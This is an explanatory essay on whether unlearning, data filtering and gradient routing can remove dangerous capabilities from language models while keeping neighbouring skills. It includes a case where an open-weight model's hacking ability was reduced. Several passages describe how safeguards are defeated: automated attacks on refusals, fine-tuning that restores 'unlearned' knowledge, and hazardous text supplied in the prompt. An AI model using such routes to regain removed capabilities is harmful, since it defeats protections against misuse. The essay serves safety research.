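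*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) tried to remove knowledge from a small Gemma model by changing individual features. One feature that was active on the WMDP biology questions responded to text about evolution, mutation and natural selection. Setting it to zero had no noticeable effect. Later work, such as *AbsTopK* (2025), forces chosen features to negative values whenever they become active. This pushes the activations in the opposite direction instead of only removing the feature's contribution, so the technique resembles RMU with a more carefully chosen direction.

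The choice of feature did matter in the Gemma experiment. Randomly chosen features either caused no unlearning or had large side effects, and only features related to biology removed much knowledge with little other damage. But biology includes ordinary topics such as natural selection. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) searched for features relevant to biological hazards and found ones described as "cellular functions" and "genetics". These are about biology, which the paper presents as topical precision, but they don't separate dangerous biology from the rest.

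The usual tests are unlikely to expose that weakness. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) measures retention on part of MMLU, and *AbsTopK* counts only settings that keep MMLU accuracy above 0.99. A particular neighbour of the target could still be harmed while the average score stays above that limit.

### Erased or suppressed?

So far, a low score has counted as removal. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, an online summary of Li and colleagues' work, states that unlearning methods remove hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether". Some evidence supported this. Simple classifiers trained on the activations of RMU models recovered the right answers only slightly more often than guessing would. An automated attack that got past the original Yi model's refusals in under 50 steps still failed on the unlearned model after 2,500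 steps, though the researchers tried only one question from each field.

But Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on the cybersecurity forget set restored the model's performance. This result is hard to interpret, because the fine-tuning might have uncovered the old knowledge or taught it again.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes an experiment that distinguishes between these explanations. It uses a strict definition of erasure for facts that can't be inferred from other facts, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has erased such a fact only if the final parameters would be the same, apart from random variation in training, had the answer been the other year. Formally, the mutual information *I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) must be zero, where *Y* is the answer and *U*(θ) is the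 parameters after unlearning.

Nobody can calculate that for a real model, so they estimate it in four steps:

1. Collect facts that don't help anyone guess one another, and divide them at random into a group T (628 facts) and a group V (157 facts).
2. Unlearn both groups.
3. Retrain the model on T only.
4. Test it on V.

Retraining the model on T can't teach it V, because T contains no information about V. If accuracy on V rises again, the facts in V must have been in the parameters all along.

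Deeb and Roger tested whether retraining a model on some unlearned facts restores the others. They used dates of historical events, MMLU questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They applied RMU and two other unlearning methods, each at a strength that reduced accuracy on retained material by at most 5 per cent. They then retrained both the unlearned model and the original on some of the facts and tested them on the rest. The *recovery rate* is the unlearned model's accuracy on this test divided by the original model's. For knowledge from pretraining, it was at least 88 per cent with every method.

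This implies that the methods had mostly suppressed the forget set as a group, because retraining on some of its facts brought back others that were related to them only by being in the set. Under Harding and Sharadin's analysis, such easy recovery is evidence that the model had the ability throughout. *R* can therefore mislead in both directions, because the target may still be there and a damaged neighbour may also be only suppressed. In one series of RMU runs, stronger unlearning lowered accuracy on retained material to as little as 25 per cent, yet retraining still brought back most of the "forgotten" dates.

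A model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of the questions right, so if the original scores 75 per cent, complete erasure would give a recovery rate of about 33 per cent, not zero. Deeb and Roger's main exception came when they fine-tuned a model on invented people's birthdays and then unlearned them. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35 per cent, roughly what one would expect from erasure, while the rate for the third, RMU, remained high. Facts learned in fine-tuning may be stored more superficially and be easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining, so tests that use them can make a method look more effective than it would be on pretraining knowledge.

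*PrivUn* (2026) reports a similar pattern for private data. Unlearning a small part of a collection also suppressed related data outside that part, and harder tests recovered both. The suppression did not follow logical relations such as who knew whom, so a developer could not have predicted its extent from the meaning of the data alone.

A low recovery rate in Deeb and Roger's test doesn't prove erasure, because a method might hide each fact in a different way, and retraining on T would then not help with V. The test also doesn't work for skills, because nobody can divide a skill like programming into two halves such that practising one teaches nothing about the other. For skills, researchers have to rely on weaker evidence, such as how quickly the skill returns. Some of Michaud and colleagues' pruned networks never regained the second skill, so erasure is at least possible in small networks.

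### The dual-use argument

Better methods might erase facts completely, but there is an argument that no method can remove dangerous skills without harming harmless ones. Barez and colleagues, cited by Rinberg and colleagues, observed in 2025 that models can rebuild a removed capability from fragments of harmless knowledge. Suppose every component of a harmful skill is also necessary for some harmless task. Removing any component would then damage a harmless task, but leaving them all in place would let the model reassemble the skill.

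The argument assumes that a model with all the parts can assemble the whole, which is partly true. Learning the parts made the whole much easier to learn in the parity experiment, but it didn't produce the combined skill by itself in the logic experiment. Leaving the parts in place probably makes a skill easier to recover without making recovery automatic. A developer may be satisfied if recovery takes more expertise and computing power than most attackers have.

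The better reply is that some components may have no important harmless use. A dangerous project may depend on a few specialist facts that almost nobody else needs and that no one could work out from general knowledge. Removing them would block the project with little harm to other uses. Li and colleagues make this case for biology, where they think a model could lose its knowledge of historical weapons programmes without becoming much worse at general biology or at developing countermeasures. They are less confident about cybersecurity, where defenders need most of the same knowledge as attackers, and they chose not to remove chemistry knowledge because the loss of general ability might outweigh the benefit.

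The reply is much more convincing for facts than for skills. If Anthropic is right that Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from general improvements, there may be no specialist bottleneck to remove. Biology is more promising, but where to draw the boundary is still a matter of judgement. Of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions, 228 are about viral vectors, which doctors use in gene therapy. Li and colleagues believed public access to this knowledge offered little benefit and could do harm, so they included the questions, but a gene therapist might disagree.

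Even when a capability has a real bottleneck, removing it only helps if the model loses the facts and the user can't supply them. Deeb and Roger's results cast doubt on whether the model loses them, which is one reason to filter hazardous text out of pretraining instead. Removal also doesn't help with facts a user can easily look up, because a model that keeps its general knowledge of biology can read a paper and apply it.

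Li and colleagues propose avoiding part of the dilemma by giving the public the unlearned model and giving approved virologists and security professionals the original. Because approved experts would lose nothing, the developer could remove a wider area of knowledge and accept more harm to neighbouring capabilities. Students and other ordinary users would lose those capabilities, and the developer would have to verify who its expert users are and keep the original model's parameters secure.

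## Can a model be trained so that it never gains one capability but keeps its neighbours?

Unlearning methods often suppress knowledge without removing it from the parameters, as Deeb and Roger's retraining test showed. A developer can avoid that problem by keeping the material out of training. But the developer still has to decide what to leave out, and a model that never reads about one subject may learn related subjects less well.

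### A threshold as a boundary

The simplest approach is *document filtering*. A classifier, usually a small language model, scores each training document from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be about the unwanted subject. The developer discards every document that scores above a chosen threshold.

A filter's *recall* is the share of unwanted documents that it catches, and its *precision* is the share of discarded documents that were unwanted. In this invented example, the training data contain 100 documents on making pathogens and 900 on general biology.

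| Threshold | Pathogen documents removed | General biology documents removed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 20 | 60% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 135 | 90% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 99 | 450 | 99% | 18% |

The developer decides where the dangerous subject ends by choosing a cutoff in the classifier's ranking of documents. With a cutoff of 0.9, the model still trains on 40 documents about making pathogens. With a cutoff of 0.1, it trains on only one, but it loses half its general biology documents.

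Real filters involve similar losses. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report that one filter for hazardous biology had a recall of 98 per cent and a precision of only 44 per cent. It therefore discarded about 125 harmless documents for every 98 hazardous ones it caught.

### Filtering by token

A document can be harmless except for one sentence. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of an article about growing vegetables in water that briefly mentions E. coli and salmonella. A document filter has to keep or remove the whole article. If it keeps the article, even the brief mention may matter, because models can learn from fragments. GPT-2 picked up some basic French from occasional phrases in English documents.

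Rathi and Radford therefore filter individual tokens, in two ways. The first, *loss masking*, changes what the model learns to predict. Training normally minimises the sum of −log *p* over all tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With loss masking, training minimises

−(*m*₁ log *p*₁ + *m*₂ log *p*₂ + *m*₃ log *p*₃ + …)

where *m* is 0 for an unwanted token and 1 for any other. The model reads the unwanted tokens but gets no practice at producing them. The second way, *removal*, also replaces each unwanted token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it. This makes the surrounding text less coherent.

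To train a classifier for medical tokens, Rathi and Radford needed text with every medical token labelled. They took the labels from a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, using 600 units with medical descriptions. They counted a token as medical if at least two of these units were unusually active on it. They required two because many biochemistry tokens activate a general health unit. They then spread the label to adjacent tokens on which any medical unit was active, so that it would cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.

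Running the autoencoder on the whole training set would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used its labels to train a small classifier. The classifier reads the text on both sides of each token, since only the context shows whether "virus" belongs to medicine or computer security. Its labels differed from the autoencoder's on about 11 per cent of tokens. A language model had classified the descriptions of the autoencoder's units as medical or not, so the line between medicine and biology came from ordinary categories and not from the network's internals.

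Token filtering consistently reduced biology capability less than document filtering did for the same reduction in medical capability, across thresholds that filtered between 3 and 50 per cent of all tokens.

### Medicine out, biology in

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. They measured each model's error at predicting medical papers, then worked out how many times less computing power an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. This "compute slowdown" increased with model size for both methods, and for the largest models it was over 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering.

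In this kind of training, computing power grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore leaves the 1.8-billion-parameter model about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters (1.8 billion ÷ √7,000). With document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model has about 330 million. The 22-million figure is below the smallest size in the series, so the 7,000-fold estimate probably involves some extrapolation, but the gap between the two methods' effects is clearly large.

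The filtered models scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. They also wrote far worse answers to common health questions, and one stated that bone cysts are "a type of bacteria". Rathi and Radford saw no noticeable overall loss in multiple-choice tests of the retained subjects, although token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine. Unlearning with RMU also did most of its unintended damage close to the target, but the damage was much larger than with filtering.

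The missing knowledge was also harder to restore. The researchers fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much text as a model that had gone through RMU, the loss-masked model 3 times as much and the token-removal model 13 times as much. Larger models needed less text relative to their original training, so filtering, like RMU, becomes easier to undo as models grow, but this happens more slowly with filtering.

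Rathi and Radford found that removing medical tokens from the training data made it easier to teach a model to refuse medical questions, although ignorance of the subject could have left the model unable to recognise it. After a little refusal training, the token-filtered models refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and didn't refuse noticeably more ordinary requests. Document-filtered models refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suspect that the token-filtered models were mostly telling familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Consistent with this, filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer might have trouble enforcing different rules for two removed subjects.

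### How well does medicine stand in for a dangerous skill?

Rathi and Radford chose medicine because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. Medicine is a reasonable test of whether filtering can separate two closely related subjects, but it differs in several ways from filtering out dangerous capabilities.

Medicine has a large vocabulary of its own, which helps a classifier find it. The exams also mainly test knowledge, as Rathi and Radford say most evaluations in this field do. They add that their classifier looks for tokens *related* to medical knowledge, whereas an ideal filter would remove the tokens that *improve* the unwanted capability. For example, a passage on debugging memory errors might teach a model a lot about exploiting them without mentioning an attack.

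Labels may also be less accurate in practice. When Rathi and Radford added errors to good labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold and training larger models, which can learn the retained subjects from the remaining data. But this made the models somewhat worse at everything. Their labels also came from models far more capable than the ones they were training, and a developer training the world's strongest model has no stronger model to label its data.

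It is also unclear whether the favourable trend with model size will continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that filtering misses, or from a few examples in its prompt.

### Ignorant models with an open book

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, had already tried document filtering on larger models and a more dangerous subject. They used it to keep models from learning the knowledge that the WMDP biology questions test. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens came in a final phase, often called mid-training, with more specialised text.

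A language model extracted key terms, such as "pathogen", from the 24,453 documents in the WMDP biology forget set. The strong filter removed every training document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.42 per cent of the documents in pretraining and 9.36 per cent in the final phase. A weaker filter did the same in pretraining, but in the final phase it passed these documents to a classifier and removed only those the classifier also flagged, 4.96 per cent of the total. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

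Filtering left the models with little knowledge of the target material, and O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss in unrelated capabilities. Filtering is more likely to weaken related capabilities, because a rule that removes any document with two suspicious terms will also remove a lot of ordinary microbiology.

The models also resisted fine-tuning on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, while earlier safeguards usually failed within several hundred steps. This is to be expected if the models never learned the knowledge, since an attacker has to teach it rather than uncover it. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05 per cent of the original training data, so the protection is much stronger against a casual user than against a well-funded group with a good collection of relevant texts.

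O'Brien and colleagues then gave the filtered models the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool might, and found that the models could use it. Circuit breaking, an unlearning-style safeguard that scrambles the model's activations on harmful text, helped prevent this. No defence they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information.

Harding and Sharadin count the contents of the prompt as part of the background conditions, so on their account these models lacked the capability in a closed-book test and had at least some of it in an open-book one. Filtering removed facts but not the ability to read a technical document and apply it, which the models had presumably learned from the rest of their training data.

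### Steering a subject into parameters that developers can delete

Every data filter misses some unwanted material, and an ordinary model learns from it. *Gradient routing*, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, is meant to address this. The developer leaves the unwanted material in the training data but makes the model store what it learns from that material in a small, reserved set of parameters, then deletes those parameters after training.

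Shilov and colleagues developed an improved version called Selective Gradient Masking. They reserve one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) and 64 neurons in each block of the network. Call these parameters θ_F, for "forget", and all the others θ_R, for "retain". Training normally moves every parameter a small step against its gradient, so that θ becomes θ − η*g*, where *g* is the gradient and η is the step size. The new rule depends on the label:

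| Training text | While the model predicts | Update to θ_F | Update to θ_R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Uses all parameters | θ_F − η*g*_F | None |
| Labelled as harmless | Has θ_F set to 0 | None | θ_R − η*g*_R |
| Unlabelled | Uses all parameters | θ_F − η*g*_F | θ_R − η*g*_R |

The first row stops known unwanted text from changing the main network. The second trains the main network to work without the reserved parameters, so deleting them later does little harm. The third covers text the classifier is unsure about, which in practice is most of the data.

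The original version of gradient routing blocked gradients at activations instead of at parameters. This also changed the gradients of parameters further back in the network, and let some of the unwanted material influence parameters outside the reserved set. In Shilov and colleagues' tests, the new rule was better at both keeping the harmless material and removing the unwanted material.

### When the labels are wrong

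Unwanted text without a label can change the main network, as the third row of the table shows, but in practice it changes it very little. One reason is that the reserved parameters have already learned most of the same material from labelled text, which leaves little for the main network to learn. Suppose a toy model has one main parameter, θ_R, and one reserved parameter, θ_F. Its output is θ_R + θ_F, the correct output for Spanish text is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. If labelled Spanish text has already raised θ_F to 0.9 while θ_R is still 0, the error on an unlabelled Spanish example is only 0.1. The gradient for θ_R is then a tenth of what it would be if θ_F were 0.

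Real networks have a further advantage, because once a model has started to use the reserved parameters for a subject, more text on that subject tends to change those same parameters. Shilov and colleagues measured how strongly test examples would change each set of parameters if no rule restricted the changes. Unwanted text would mainly change the reserved parameters, and harmless text would mainly change the others.

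They tested this on a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted material. In one run, 20 per cent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the researchers deleted the reserved parameters, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. The "leakage" was therefore 965,000 ÷ 144 million, or 0.7 per cent. A data filter would have had 100 per cent leakage by definition, because an ordinary model learns normally from every document the filter misses. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. The method made the model's English slightly worse.

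The second experiment was closer to real use. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using the topic labels from Wikipedia's own classifier. They compared their method with a weak filter, which removed biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

| Method | Loss of biology | Performance on the neighbouring subjects | Text needed to relearn biology |
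|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | Smallest of the three | Best of the three | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | Middle | Worst | 92 million tokens |
| Selective Gradient Masking | Largest | Middle | 92 million tokens |

(A model treated with RMU relearned biology from 13 million tokens.)

Articles on medicine and chemistry contain some biology. The weak filter keeps these articles, so the model learns biology from them, while the strict filter removes them, along with the medicine and chemistry they contain. Gradient masking partly avoids this choice, but it needs about 5 per cent more computing power to reach the same general performance.

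But even the weak filter made the model worse at the neighbouring subjects than no filter did, although it removed no articles labelled as medicine or chemistry and left more training time for them. Models apparently learn some medicine from biology articles, so even perfect labelling would not prevent this loss.

All of these models are tiny, and Shilov and colleagues measured only how well they predicted text, not whether they could do anything dangerous. The researchers also expect models trained this way to use hazardous information if it appears in a prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues' models did. The method has the practical advantage of producing two models from a single training run, one for vetted experts that includes the reserved parameters and one for everybody else that leaves them out.

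### Moonshot and hacking

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and announced that it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the decision to growing fears that autonomous AI could accelerate hacking. Moonshot was about to make the model's parameters public and could not have withdrawn them afterwards.

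According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as it went through more post-training. Moonshot traced the improvement to security content in the general mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the public release, the company removed security material from both stages but kept general programming tasks.

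Moonshot then tested exploit development on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model got the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code chosen by the attacker. Within three attempts, a separate version of the model trained without the removal succeeded at 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released model succeeded at 81.0 per cent.

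The removal therefore lowered the score by 9.5 points. A drop near the top of a scale can look smaller than it is, and this one doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But Maier notes that the released model is still substantially stronger at this than its predecessor, Kimi K3, so a good part of the improvement came from something other than the material Moonshot removed.

Outside tests also show that the released model is still a strong hacker. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports results on three new cyber ranges with stronger defences. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026, though neither completed the hardest range. In July, AISI had estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, and it thinks this gap has broadly held. If the removal weakened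 the model, the effect was too small to put it further behind closed models than open-weight models usually are.

According to Maier, Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid extending the frontier of hacking ability with an open-weight model, and it said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The model still seems to program well after the removal. Kimi's launch post lists a score of 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2 for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Calculating the removal measure *R* requires programming scores for both versions of K3.1 Pro, but Maier's account of the comparison gives only exploit scores.

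### Do facts filter out more cleanly than skills?

Filtering the training data reduced medical exam scores to chance but lowered a hacking score by only 9.5 points. One explanation is that a fact appears in particular documents, whereas a skill such as hacking builds on general abilities that a model can learn from almost any data. Anthropic's account of how Claude Mythos Preview learned to hack fits this explanation.

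The comparison is not a fair test, though. Rathi and Radford filtered all of their training data, as did O'Brien and colleagues, while Moonshot started from Kimi K3, which had already been pretrained on data that may have included many security manuals. Kimi K3.1 Pro is also more than a thousand times larger than Rathi and Radford's largest model, so it may need far fewer examples to learn the same thing. The tests also differed, since the medical exams were closed-book while Moonshot's benchmark supplied the source code and a hint. That makes the benchmark closer to the open-book condition in which O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models also did well.

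Kimi K3 is some evidence against a very close link between hacking and general ability. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI and its US counterpart tested the model in July on benchmarks that included ExploitBench. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 for leading US models.

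The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects this with an allegation by the US science adviser Michael Kratsios that Moonshot trained K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If the allegation is true, K3 may have learned much of Fable's general ability from examples that contained little hacking. K3.1 Pro scored 61.2 per cent on Moonshot's internal test of long programming tasks, only slightly above K3's 55.95 per cent, but it was substantially better at writing exploits. That might mean that writing exploits requires something beyond the skills this test measures, or only that small improvements compound over the many steps of an exploit.

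Shilov and colleagues' Spanish experiment is a clearer problem for the hypothesis. Speaking a language is a skill, yet filtering removes it very cleanly if the labels are good, because a model learns almost no Spanish from English stories. Biology is largely factual, yet removing it made a model worse at medicine and chemistry. The important difference may therefore be whether a model learns the unwanted capability and its neighbours from the same material. Many facts appear mainly in documents about them, which would explain why filtering usually removes facts well. Hacking should be hard to separate from programming, because a model can learn so much of it from programming material.

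A developer could test this by training two copies of a model from scratch, one of them without any security text. Both copies would take a closed-book quiz on known flaws and attack tools and attempt exploit tasks with the source code supplied. If exploit skill depends mainly on material it shares with other skills, the filtered copy should do very badly on the quiz but only somewhat worse on the exploits. Removing low-level programming text as well should lower the exploit score much further, but the model would also lose much of its ability to find and repair the same flaws.
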